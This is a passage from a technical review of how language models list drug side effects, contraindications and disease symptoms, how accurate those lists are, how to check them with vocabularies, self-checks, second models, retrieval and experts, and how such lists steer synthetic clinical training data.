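The closest thing to a direct test covers radiation treatment rather than drugs. Seah, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Identify Side Effects of Breast Cancer Radiation Treatments?*, gave seven models the records of 21 fictional patients and asked for the side effects of each patient's radiation. The reference came from the consent forms of two medical centres, with contributions from more than seven breast radiation oncologists. It contained roughly 20 to 30 side effects for most patients. The models first answered freely and then, in a separate test, had to give 20 to 30 items:

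| Model | Precision, free | Recall, free | Precision, 20–30 items | Recall, 20–30 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| o4-mini | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.32 |

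For a patient with 25 recorded side effects, GPT-5.3 would list about 19 if the prompt didn't specify a number, and 15 of them would be correct. When more were requested, the list grew to about 25 items but still had only 14 or 15 correct ones, even though the requested number was about right for these patients. Some of the errors were absurd, such as bladder inflammation, which is a side effect of radiation to the pelvis.

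All seven models recalled rare side effects less often than common ones. GPT-5.3's recall was 0.82 for common effects, 0.57 for rare ones and 0.72 for extremely rare ones. These figures are averages over four prompts, two of which gave the model the clinicians' list to choose from, so unaided recall was probably lower. The five smaller models also tended to miss long-term effects, such as scarring of the breast, but GPT-5.3 and o4-mini recalled long-term effects better than short-term ones. Seah and colleagues' conclusion that models tend to miss long-term effects therefore holds only for the smaller models.

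Small changes to a patient's record altered the lists substantially. When the researchers added the type or location of the radiation, the overlap between GPT-5.3's lists before and after the change averaged 0.53. Some of that change is appropriate, because radiation to different areas has different effects. The researchers also generated only one answer per prompt, so the figure includes any variation GPT-5.3 would have shown if given the same record twice.

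Anyone who repeats this test for drugs will need a reference, and the existing ones have flaws. *A dataset of 200 structured product labels annotated for adverse drug reactions* notes that 1.2% of the side effects SIDER extracted from labels were conditions the drug treats. A label can also list effects that the drug may not cause. Kuhn and colleagues explain that some entries come from doctors' reports after a drug is on the market, which are less reliable evidence of cause than clinical trials.

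*SIDEKICK* (2026) describes a newer database of side effects, indications and contraindications from more than 50,000 FDA labels. It uses identifiers from the HPO, Mondo and RxNorm, which makes it convenient for scoring. But its developers used a language model to extract the facts, so it may share some mistakes with the lists scored against it.

None of these databases records which side effects a drug does not have. A smaller reference does, for four serious events, including liver injury and acute kidney failure. *Combining a Pharmacological Network Model with a Bayesian Signal Detection Algorithm* reports that it pairs 181 drugs with these events, with 164 positive examples and 234 negative ones. If a model's output linked a drug to an event in one of the negative pairs, that would count as an error, whereas a side effect missing from the other databases may be real but unrecorded.

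### What written sources record about contraindications

The most detailed study of contraindications is by Rayeed and colleagues (November 2026). They suspected that ordinary text contains much more about what a drug treats than about who should not take it, and that models trained on it have the same gap.

They chose 574 drugs from PrimeKG and sampled three indications and three contraindications for each, which gave 1,722 facts of each kind. A program then searched each drug's Wikipedia article and up to 40 PubMed abstracts for the disease's name or a synonym. Half of the abstracts came from a search for adverse effects and contraindications, so that the search would not favour benefits. The researchers found FDA labels for 472 of the drugs and searched those too.

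| Source | Indications named | Contraindications named |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% |
| Wikipedia and PubMed together | 29.0% | 15.9% |
| Whole FDA label | 23.7% | 22.9% |
| The label's own section for each relation | 19.1% | 2.6% |

Well-known drugs have longer articles and more abstracts, so Rayeed and colleagues compared each drug only with itself. For drug $d$, let $I_d$ and $C_d$ be the numbers of indications and contraindications that the text names, $\bar I_d$ and $\bar C_d$ the numbers that it leaves out, and $N_d$ the total of all four. The pooled odds ratio is

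$$OR=\frac{\sum_d I_d\,\bar C_d/N_d}{\sum_d C_d\,\bar I_d/N_d}$$

In Wikipedia and PubMed together, the odds that an indication was mentioned were about twice the odds for a contraindication of the same drug (odds ratio 2.19). In whole FDA labels, the odds ratio was 1.05, which is no detectable difference. The gap in Wikipedia and PubMed was largest for drugs with only a few recorded facts and had almost disappeared for those with 13 or more.

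The 2.6% in the last row is low, even though drug labels have a "Contraindications" section, because PrimeKG uses the word loosely. Four annotators read a sample of the sentences that named a contraindicated disease. They found that 10% to 11% of the sentences forbade the drug, while 82% to 83% warned of a risk, such as heart attacks with the painkiller ketorolac. Labels put most such warnings in other sections. The study is therefore mainly about safety warnings rather than strict contraindications.

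Even whole labels name fewer than a quarter of the facts, partly because PrimeKG uses very specific terms. The label of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin warns prominently about myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. PrimeKG records "adult-onset myasthenia gravis", so the program did not count the warning as a match.

### What models know about contraindications

For the closed-book test, Rayeed and colleagues used 600 indications, 600 contraindications and 600 off-label uses (uses outside a drug's official approval). They gave five Qwen2.5 models the start of a sentence, such as "X is a drug that must not be given to patients who have", and checked which of five diseases each model gave the highest probability as the ending. One disease was correct and the other four were random, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

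| Qwen2.5 model | Indications | Off-label uses | Contraindications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 31.5% | 28.5% | 22.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 45.7% | 35.8% | 25.3% |
| 3 billion | 45.3% | 32.7% | 24.2% |
| 7 billion | 50.8% | 35.0% | 23.8% |
| 14 billion | 49.8% | 35.8% | 27.2% |

Accuracy on indications rose by 18.3 points from the smallest model to the largest, while accuracy on contraindications rose by 5 points and stayed close to chance.

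A harder version had 450 questions about indications and 406 about contraindications. The wrong options were closely related diseases wherever possible, and the models could also choose "Not enough information to tell". The gap between the two kinds of question remained, but the models failed in different ways:

| Model | Indications correct | Contraindications correct | Contraindications wrong | Contraindications declined |
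|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 36.0% | 28.1% | 71.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.0% | 25.1% | 24.1% | 50.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 56.0% | 33.0% | 64.0% | 3.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 58.7% | 12.8% | 19.7% | 67.5% |

OLMo 2 gave the most correct answers about contraindications, but nearly two thirds of its answers were wrong. Qwen2.5 7B didn't always answer, and about half the answers it gave were right. If the models behave similarly when they write lists, OLMo 2's lists would contain many false contraindications and Qwen's would leave out many real ones. The number of correct answers alone doesn't show a user whether to expect false entries or missing ones.

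The models could use a safety fact when the prompt contained it. The researchers added a passage from Wikipedia and PubMed to the prompt. When the passage named the right disease, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 points on indications, averaged over the three larger models. Passages from FDA labels helped more on safety questions. On the 135 contraindication questions whose answer appeared in the label, accuracy was 40.0% with the Wikipedia and PubMed passage and 55.8% with the label passage.

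On the 211 questions whose answer did not appear in the label, the label passage lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Across all the contraindication questions, it raised accuracy by only 3.2 points, which could have been chance. The researchers also excerpted the passages from around mentions of the correct answer or its disease family, which a search program in real use could not do.

The study is limited to models with at most 14 billion parameters. The pharmacy scores in *DrugRAG* suggest that much larger models know far more, so the flat trend for contraindications may well not hold for GPT-5 or its successors. However, *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications* (2025) reports fairly low accuracy for two slightly more capable models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, when they answered 300 questions about pregnancy, children's ages and drug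 interactions without retrieved text.

The other limit is that the questions are multiple-choice, and the same models would probably do worse if they had to list contraindications themselves. The harder questions are an exception, because they sometimes require distinctions that a list doesn't need. For ciprofloxacin, Qwen2.5 7B chose "myasthenia gravis with thymus hyperplasia" instead of the adult-onset form and got no credit. A list that included plain "myasthenia gravis" would have given a doctor the right warning.

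Contraindications can also depend on the form of a drug, which a model's list or PrimeKG may not record. The system in the NHS study repeatedly treated creams and other topical products as if they carried the same risks as tablets. *FDARxBench* (2026) includes a closed-book test based on 700 FDA labels, partly to catch answers that rely on memorised facts about a different formulation.

### Does missing text explain the omissions?

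Rayeed and colleagues think that models miss contraindications mainly because the text they learned from seldom mentions them. The general idea has earlier support from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), in which Kandpal, Deng and colleagues found that models answered a question more accurately when the training data contained more documents relevant to it. But a drug's popularity can't explain why models know its indications better than its contraindications, since both concern the same drug. Rayeed and colleagues therefore counted individual facts.

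Some of their results fit the explanation well. The order of the three relations is the same in Wikipedia as in the models' scores, with indications first, off-label uses second and contraindications last. The 14-billion-parameter model also did better on facts that Wikipedia names:

| Qwen2.5 14B | Wikipedia names the fact | Wikipedia does not name it |
|---|---|---|
| Indications | 84.2% | 42.9% |
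| Contraindications | 40.0% | 26.2% |

But the same table shows that coverage can't fully explain the model's accuracy. The model got 84.2% of the named indications right but only 40.0% of the named contraindications. It even did slightly better on indications that Wikipedia leaves out than on contraindications that Wikipedia includes. With only 40 named contraindications, the 40.0% could easily be off by 15 points, but that is far too little to close the gap.

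Rayeed and colleagues suggest that prominence matters, since an article usually opens with what a drug treats and puts its warnings in long lists. Wikipedia articles also often say that a drug treats "bacterial infections" without naming the specific infection, which may give a model part of the answer, but they rarely name even the broad group for a contraindication. The drug's name can help too. A model that knows only the ending "-cillin" can choose an infection from five random diseases, but the ending is less help in working out who should avoid the drug. Better scores on indications may therefore partly reflect better guessing. PrimeKG's loose use of "contraindication" could also matter, because a model asked who "must not" take a drug has some reason to reject a condition that only calls for caution.

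Wikipedia and PubMed are stand-ins for training data that most developers don't publish. OLMo 3's data are public, so Mo and colleagues could count how often each drug's name occurs in them. The more often a name occurred, the more the model relied on the full name (correlations of 0.17 to 0.19) and, in the multiple-choice test, the less it relied on the ending (−0.21). These correlations are weak, and in the open-question test the correlation for the ending was not significant. The calculation also left out the drugs about which the model seemed to know nothing, for which frequency might matter most.

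The finding that models' scores for rare diseases did not vary with prevalence is weak evidence against the coverage explanation, because prevalence is a poor measure of how much has been written about a disease. A disease with a few hundred patients may be the subject of many papers because it revealed how a gene works, while a more common one may get only a short entry in a handbook. A fair test would count the passages that mention a disease together with each of its symptoms, then check whether the model lists the well-covered symptoms more often. Nobody has yet run this test, though OLMo's public data make it possible and Rayeed and colleagues propose a similar one for drug facts.

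The stronger objection is that a model can leave out facts it has learned. GPT-4's recall of treatments rose from 14% to 60% with a different prompt, and a change in training text can't explain that increase. GPT-5.3's recall of radiation side effects rose from 60% to 87% when it could choose from the clinicians' list. That comparison probably overstates what the model knew, because every item on the list was a side effect of some kind of breast radiation, so even careless choices would often be right.

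Omissions therefore seem to have at least two causes, which a user can partly tell apart by asking in a different way. If a new prompt or a direct question about the missing item brings it out, the first prompt caused the omission. If several prompts fail, the fact may be missing from the model's weights, and more prompting is unlikely to help. Warnings that appear only in FDA labels are likely candidates for this second kind of omission. Rayeed and colleagues found 1,172 contraindications that were in neither Wikipedia nor the PubMed abstracts. Of these, 11.4% were in the labels, including a dangerous heart rhythm with the antifungal drug ketoconazole.

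## Checking and repairing a list before use

The repairs below are ordered roughly from quickest to slowest. A program can look up 300 names in a vocabulary in seconds, while a doctor may need days to read a large set of symptom lists.

| Repair | Errors it can remove | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Map the names to a vocabulary | Duplicates, invented names, items of the wrong type | False relations between real things |
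| Ask the same model about each item | Slips that the model can recognise when asked directly | Mistakes the model learned in training |
| Ask a second model | Mistakes peculiar to the first model | Mistakes that both models learned |
| Retrieve a document | False relations that the document contradicts | Errors on matters the document doesn't cover |
| Have an expert review the items | All of the above | Whatever the expert overlooks |

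All five repairs work on items already in the list, so they can raise precision but can't add missing items. In the earlier example of ten symptoms, four of which matched a reference list of 15, a perfect check would raise precision from 0.40 to 1.00 and leave recall at 0.27. Only further elicitation or a curated source can supply the 11 missing symptoms.

### Mapping names to a vocabulary

Every list is worth mapping, and names without a match are worth trying again. Groza and colleagues asked three small models for synonyms of each unmatched phrase and ran the matching software again. If a phrase still had no match, they kept it as plain text.

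A match can also be wrong. Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models*, ran two standard matching programs, MetaMap and scispaCy, on 40 answer options from medical exam questions, which are short phrases without context, much like list items. The programs often proposed several UMLS concepts for one option. The researchers judged every proposal by hand and found that only 35.6% of MetaMap's and 46.7% of scispaCy's were correct. The rest were wrong or too general to be useful. But MetaMap proposed at least one correct concept for every option, and scispaCy did so for 36 of the 40. The right identifier is therefore usually among the candidates, but the user needs a second step to pick it out.

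Current models still shouldn't write the identifiers themselves. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 label hospital discharge summaries with SNOMED CT codes from memory. Depending on the model and the prompt, between 19% and 55% of the distinct codes did not exist in the US edition. Most of these were easy to catch because a SNOMED code ends in a check digit that software can calculate from the other digits, and the invented codes usually had the wrong one. Retired codes, which made up another 3% to 5%, are harder to spot because they were once valid.

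When the models chose from five candidates that a search program had found, invented codes almost disappeared, but recall was only 23% to 25%. The low recall deserves some suspicion because Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing system, and they used that system to build part of the reference. The figures for invented codes don't have this problem, since anyone can check whether a code exists.

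### Asking the model to check itself

Checking a list against a vocabulary won't catch a real symptom listed under a real disease that doesn't cause it. The easiest way to look for such errors is to ask the model about each item separately.

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early version and tests it on list questions. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would expose mistakes in it, answers those questions, and then revises the draft. In the paper's example, a draft list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton. The model then answers "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" with "Chicago" and drops her from the list.

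Dhuliawala and colleagues used Llama 65B, a model from early 2023, on 56 questions about people of a given profession born in a given city. Precision rose from 0.17 to 0.36. The average number of wrong names per answer fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. They call this loss relatively small, although it is more than a third of the correct names.

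The method works because a model can often answer a direct question about something it got wrong in a list. Only about 17% of the names in the drafts were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the separate questions correctly. Checks worked better when the draft was not in the prompt, because the model tended to repeat what it had written. On a harder set of lists, open questions also gave higher precision than yes/no questions (0.22 against 0.19). For a symptom list, this suggests asking "How does this disease affect hearing?" rather than "Does this disease cause deafness?"

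The method's main weakness is that if the model learned something false, it may give the same false answer to the checking question. This isn't specific to Llama 65B, which is long out of date. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this problem for specialised fields such as engineering, and combines self-checking with retrieved documents.

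### What a self-check would do to a medical list

Li, Wang and colleagues (*Fact or Guesswork?*, 2025) measured how well models tell true medical statements from false ones. They took questions from existing medical collections, had GPT-4o-mini pick out the medical terms, and looked those terms up in the UMLS. This gave 5,820 triples of subject, relation and object, from which they built 3,000 true-or-false questions. For each true statement, they made three false ones by replacing the object with another of the same type, such as one drug with another.

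Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a model that rejected every statement would be right 75% of the time. The Llama 3 models averaged 68%. Anyone planning to filter a list needs to know how often the model accepts true statements and how often it rejects false ones. On average, the GPT models accepted 69% of true statements and rejected 88% of false ones.

Suppose that a list has 90 true items and 10 false ones, and the user deletes whatever the model rejects. If $P$ is the precision before the check, $a$ the share of true items accepted and $r$ the share of false items rejected, the precision afterwards is

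$$P'=\frac{aP}{aP+(1-r)(1-P)}$$

The table applies the measured rates to this invented list:

| Checker | True accepted | False rejected | True items left | False items left | New precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models | 69% | 88% | 62 | 1 | 98% |
| Claude 3 models | 78% | 77% | 70 | 2 | 97% |
| Llama 3 models | 39% | 77% | 35 | 2 | 94% |
| MeLLaMA 13B, a medical model | 79% | 85% | 71 | 2 | 98% |

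At the GPT models' rates, the check raises precision from 90% to 98%, but it removes 28 true items along with 9 false ones. If the reference has 150 items, recall falls from 60% to 41%. The same check helps a poor list much more. Starting from 50 true and 50 false items, it would keep about 35 true and 6 false, raising precision from 50% to 85%.

The user can review the rejected items instead of deleting them all. In the first example, the model rejects about 37 of the 100 items, including about 9 of the 10 errors. A person who reads only those 37 can put the 28 true items back.

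On a list the model wrote itself, a self-check will probably lose fewer true items than in the table and keep more false ones, because a model is likely to accept an item it has just written, whether or not it is true. Its own mistakes are also more plausible than the false statements in the test, which Li and colleagues made by random replacement. Some of those were absurd, although GPT-4o-mini did accept that a multivitamin tablet contains the cholesterol drug Lipitor. The models in the test date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well do better. A user can measure how often a current model rejects true items and accepts false ones by testing it on a mix of curated facts and plausible false statements.

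Accuracy also varied by subject. It was 93% for statements about clinical drugs but 41% for signs and symptoms, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Li and colleagues attribute the low score to rare terms such as "swallow syncope", which means fainting set off by swallowing. They found that the subjects with the lowest accuracy also tended to have terms that appear less often in PubMed, but the comparison covers only ten subjects, so it is weak evidence for the cause. Whatever the cause, the low score is a concern for conditional lists because many of them contain symptoms.

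### Confidence scores

A user can ask the model for a probability instead of a yes or no and keep only the items above some threshold. This works as expected if the model is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the statements it gives a probability of 0.8 are true.

Li and colleagues sorted the open models' answers into 20 bands by stated probability and compared each band with the share of statements that were true. No model was well calibrated across the whole range. The general-purpose models were erratic, overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others. The medical model Meditron 7B was overconfident between 0.4 and 0.8, while MeLLaMA 13B was fairly accurate above 0.5 and overconfident below it.

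A threshold of 0.8 therefore doesn't guarantee that 80% of the items near it are true. The scores may still rank items usefully, which would explain why discarding low-confidence names improved the encyclopedia articles that Saeed and Razniewski generated. To choose a threshold, the user can check a few dozen items at several score levels and see where errors become too frequent.

### Why a second model adds less than it seems to

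Developers already use agreement between models instead of human checking. *Clinical Knowledge Graph Construction and Evaluation with Multi-LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and GPT-4o to validate a graph of facts about cancer patients, without any human labels.

How much a second opinion is worth depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false items that each model accepts, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false items that both accept as

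$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false items and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept only 0.5%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, which is about what the researchers measured for models' written answers, both accept 2.1%, about four times as many. If the first model also accepts every false item that the better model accepts, both accept 5%, the same as using the better model alone.

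Models share mistakes partly because they are trained on many of the same websites, books and papers. If many pages repeat a false claim about a disease, several models may learn it. If those sources seldom mention a drug's warnings, several models may mark a true contraindication as false, so agreement that an item is false isn't safe evidence either.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a badly written question or a mistake in the answer key would affect every model's results in the same way.

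Choosing a second model from another company does little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models and found that up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. The second model's accuracy matters at least as much as who made it.

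A majority vote among many models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote did not always select it. High confidence is not a reliable sign of a correct answer either. In a small test of difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were often confident when they chose the same wrong answer.

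One simple check requires no reference and doesn't assume that agreement makes a claim correct. The user asks about a statement and its opposite in separate prompts, such as "deafness is a feature of this disease" and "deafness is not a feature of this disease". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in writing. The rest went undetected because at least one model consistently accepted the false claim and rejected its opposite.

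### Checking against a document

Retrieval lets the model check an item against retrieved text as well as its own memory. In the true-or-false test by Li and colleagues, retrieval raised the share of true statements GPT-4o accepted from 64% to 99%, and the share of false statements it rejected from 92% to 96%. At those rates, the model would keep, on average, 89 of the 90 true items in the invented 100-item list and fewer than one of the 10 false ones.

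That is close to the best possible case, because the researchers had written the questions from the same collection of facts that the search covered, so the right passage was always available. Results are worse when the passage lacks the answer, as they were for contraindications missing from FDA labels. The model also has to be good enough to use the text. When given documents, Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, accepted most statements, true or false. Its acceptance of true statements rose from 50% to 96%, but its rejection of false ones fell from 58% to 14%.

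*Beyond Questions* (2026) built an automatic judge that compares facts from a model's memory with retrieved passages, and tested it on facts with known sources. The judge confirmed 91.5% of 7,479 facts from Wikipedia and 2.2% of 3,065 false versions made by swapping the object. It confirmed 56.2% of the facts from other web pages, mostly because the search missed the passage or the facts were noisy. A checker should therefore record "contradicted" and "not found" separately, since many items not found will be true.

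Claims can also be checked against a knowledge graph instead of documents. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAITH, a checker that turns a text into triples, maps both ends of each triple to the UMLS, and finds the shortest path between them. It then scores how well the links on that path fit the claim. The scoring is necessary because a drug and a disease may be directly connected by a contraindication, which doesn't support the claim that the drug treats the disease. FAITH sets aside claims it can't map as unverifiable.

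Zhou and colleagues asked doctors to mark the most incorrect claim in each flawed answer. FAITH identified these claims with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59, which is too low to delete claims automatically. But the claim doctors marked was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims 83.6% of the time, so the scores are a good way to decide what a person should read first. FAITH did worse when the researchers removed a random fifth of the graph's concepts, so gaps in the graph weaken the check.

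The evidence should include more than names and links. Zeng and colleagues gave models UMLS facts about exam questions that the models had got wrong. In a small pilot, Gemma 4 31B corrected 17.6% of its answers with links alone, and 47.1% when the evidence traced a path from the question to the answer and included definitions and concept types. Llama 3.1 8B did best with links alone, so it is worth trying both. Because the test used only questions the models had got wrong, these percentages don't account for correct answers that the extra text might spoil.

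In *VeriSim*, Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026) used details of this kind to check a model that plays a patient with a given medical record. For each medical claim the model makes, their checker retrieves the five closest UMLS entries, along with information such as a drug's class. If the record includes a drug for high blood pressure but no diabetes, the checker should accept "I take my blood pressure pill" and reject "I take my diabetes pill". The method may work less well on an elicited list, because deciding whether a symptom belongs to a disease is harder than comparing a claim with one patient's record.

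### Expert review

An expert can rarely read every item in a large collection. When Groza and colleagues looked for published support for new symptoms, they sensibly read every case in which two of their three small models had found support, plus a random sample of 400 from the 8,067 pairs of diseases and new symptoms. A reader is most likely to change the result where the models were split, and the random sample can reveal mistakes that all three made.

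Experts don't always agree. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, at least two doctors rated each answer, and their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It helps to write down in advance what counts as a symptom or a contraindication.

### What to do first

Mapping is usually enough for an open list that only has to make synthetic text more varied. The user merges synonyms, removes items of the wrong type, looks for synonyms of the unmatched names and reads the few that remain. Asking the model to verify each name is probably a mistake here, because losing 28 good names out of 90 would harm variety more than keeping a handful of odd ones. The time is better spent adding diseases to the headings that have too few, by asking the model for more or taking names from Mondo.

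A conditional list that people will treat as fact needs a different order:

1. Start from a curated source if one covers the disease or drug, and elicit only what it lacks.
2. Ask for missing items before filtering, with new prompts and in both directions, so that the additions go through the same checks as everything else.
3. Map the names and merge duplicates.
4. Search for a document that supports each relation, and store the reference with the item.
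5. Use self-checks, a second model and contradictions to decide which of the remaining items an expert should read first.
6. Have the expert read the contradicted and unsupported items, plus a random sample of the supported ones.

If the list will affect patient care, the expert should read all of it and compare it with a current label or guideline to find missing warnings.

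## Using the list to steer synthetic data

ClinGen used its lists of 300 entities to vary the prompts for synthetic sentences. The lists were apparently not checked first. A second run used names from the iBKH knowledge graph instead. No other study seems to have compared an elicited list with a curated source by using each to generate synthetic data.

### What happens without a list

*Knowledge-Infused Prompting* begins with two methods simpler than ClinGen. ZeroGen tells the model only what kind of sentence to write, and DemoGen adds a few real examples. Both methods produced far fewer distinct medical entities than real text contains, and a minority of those entities appeared repeatedly.

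The developers also measured how similar the sentences in each dataset were to one another. They turned each sentence into an embedding and averaged the cosine similarity over pairs of sentences. Identical sentences score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0.

| Source of the sentences | NCBI-Disease | CDR | HOC | MEDIQA-RQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGen | 0.528 | 0.469 | 0.512 | 0.277 |
| DemoGen | 0.281 | 0.377 | 0.463 | 0.289 |
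| ClinGen with the list | 0.155 | 0.338 | 0.432 | 0.255 |
| ClinGen with the graph | 0.180 | 0.291 | 0.440 | 0.243 |
| Real text | 0.262 | 0.268 | 0.265 | 0.164 |

ClinGen's sentences were more varied than those of the simpler methods on all four datasets. On NCBI-Disease they were also more varied than real sentences, which is not necessarily an advantage. Real abstracts discuss one disease for several sentences, while ClinGen draws a new disease for each sentence.

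Variety alone doesn't make text realistic, so the developers also compared the synthetic embeddings $X$ with the real ones $Y$. They used the central moment discrepancy, which is small when the two sets have similar averages, spreads and shapes:

$$\mathrm{CMD}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert \mathbf{E}(X)-\mathbf{E}(Y)\rVert_2}{|b-a|}+\sum_{k=2}^{5}\frac{\lVert C_k(X)-C_k(Y)\rVert_2}{|b-a|^k}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the limits of the embedding values, $\mathbf{E}$ is the average, and $C_k$ is the $k$-th central moment of each coordinate (the second is the variance). ClinGen's text was closer to real text than text from the earlier methods on all six datasets in this comparison.

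All of this work used a model from early 2023, but newer models have the same problem. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (Lehmann and Werthebach, 2026) used Gemini 3.7 Flash to write German discharge letters for testing software that removes patients' personal details. A program first drew each patient's diseases, age, surname and other attributes, mostly from curated lists and code catalogues. Without this step, all 100 letters were about cardiology patients and contained only 13 different diagnosis codes. The number of different ages fell from 61 to 14, and the entropy of the surnames fell from 6.52 to 3.14 bits, equivalent to going from about 92 equally common surnames to about 9.

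### From a drawn name to a training example

For each synthetic example, ClinGen draws a topic at random from the list or the graph, and a writing style such as "medical literature" or "patient-doctor dialogues". The styles are elicited too. The developers showed the model a few real examples and asked who might have written or spoken them. The topic and the style both go into the prompt, along with five real examples per class. If $p_j$ is the basic instruction for class $j$, $t$ the topic, $w$ the style and $\mathcal{D}$ the set of real examples, the model's output is a draw from

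$$\rho\left(\,\cdot\,;[p_j,t,w],\mathcal{D}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the model's distribution over texts. The developers collected 5,000 examples for each dataset this way. They then trained PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, first on the few real examples and then on the synthetic ones.

For disease recognition, the prompt has four instructions. The model must write a sentence about a disease, list the disease names in it, imitate the drawn style, and mention the drawn disease. If the program draws "Wilson disease" and "medical literature", the model might write "Patients with Wilson disease may develop cirrhosis" and list both diseases. In the usual format for such training, each word then gets a tag, which is B for the first word of a disease name, I for any further words of the name, and O for everything else:

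| Patients | with | Wilson | disease | may | develop | cirrhosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | O | B | I | O | O | B |

If the model follows the instructions, the name drawn from the list becomes a label. But the model also chooses the other labels, so it could leave out "cirrhosis" or add a symptom.

Lehmann and Werthebach avoided a similar problem with personal details. Their model writes placeholders instead of names and dates, and a program fills them in and records their exact positions. When they had the model write the full text and the labels itself in a test on 100 letters, the share of letters with unlabelled personal details rose from 9% to 21%.

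In ClinGen's other tasks, the topic only sets the subject. A text classification prompt asks for a sentence relevant to the topic. In relation extraction, where the trained model must decide whether two things are connected, the prompt names both things and the relation between them. The graph provides linked pairs, such as a chemical and a disease. It is less clear where the pairs come from in the elicited version, because *Knowledge-Infused Prompting* describes lists of diseases, drugs, symptoms and side effects but none of genes or proteins, which two of the relation datasets need.

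### The list and the graph on 18 datasets

The developers tested the trained models on real text from 18 datasets. The scores below are averages for each type of task. They show accuracy for inference, fact verification, sentence similarity and question answering, and F1 for the rest. "Base" and "large" are the two sizes of PubMedBERT.

| Task (number of datasets) | Best earlier method, base | List, base | Graph, base | List, large | Graph, large | All real training data, base |
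|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification (2) | 65.2 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 66.8 | 77.0 |
| Relation extraction (3) | 67.6 | 70.1 | 69.0 | 72.8 | 71.5 | 77.3 |
| Inference (3) | 61.4 | 67.2 | 64.9 | 70.5 | 70.9 | 79.2 |
| Fact verification (2) | 40.3 | 46.5 | 43.8 | 49.5 | 48.6 | 67.6 |
| Sentence similarity (1) | 70.9 | 73.3 | 72.2 | 76.2 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| Question answering (2) | 63.6 | 69.6 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 73.9 | 74.7 |
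| Entity recognition (4) | 60.5 | 63.2 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 89.7 |
| Attribute extraction (1) | 59.7 | 67.5 | 68.3 | 69.2 | 70.3 | – |

With either source, ClinGen did better than the best earlier method on every type of task. It still came out ahead with around a tenth of the synthetic examples. The gap between synthetic and real data was largest in entity recognition, where even the model trained on data generated with the graph scored 25 points below one trained on all the real data.

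The differences between the list and the graph are much smaller. At base size, the list scored better on 12 of the 18 datasets and the graph on 6. At large size, the list's lead in inference became a slight deficit, and the graph's lead in entity recognition almost disappeared. The graph's lead in question answering comes entirely from PubmedQA. On BioASQ, the other question-answering dataset, the list led by 0.7 points, which is a single question in a test of 140.

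Chance accounts for some of the differences. The developers ran everything three times with different real examples in the prompt, and they report each run separately for four datasets. On HOC, where the task is to sort sentences from cancer papers by topic, the list was 3.0 points ahead in the first run, 6.1 behind in the second and 3.5 ahead in the third. Its average lead of 0.1 points is therefore not evidence that the list helps on HOC.

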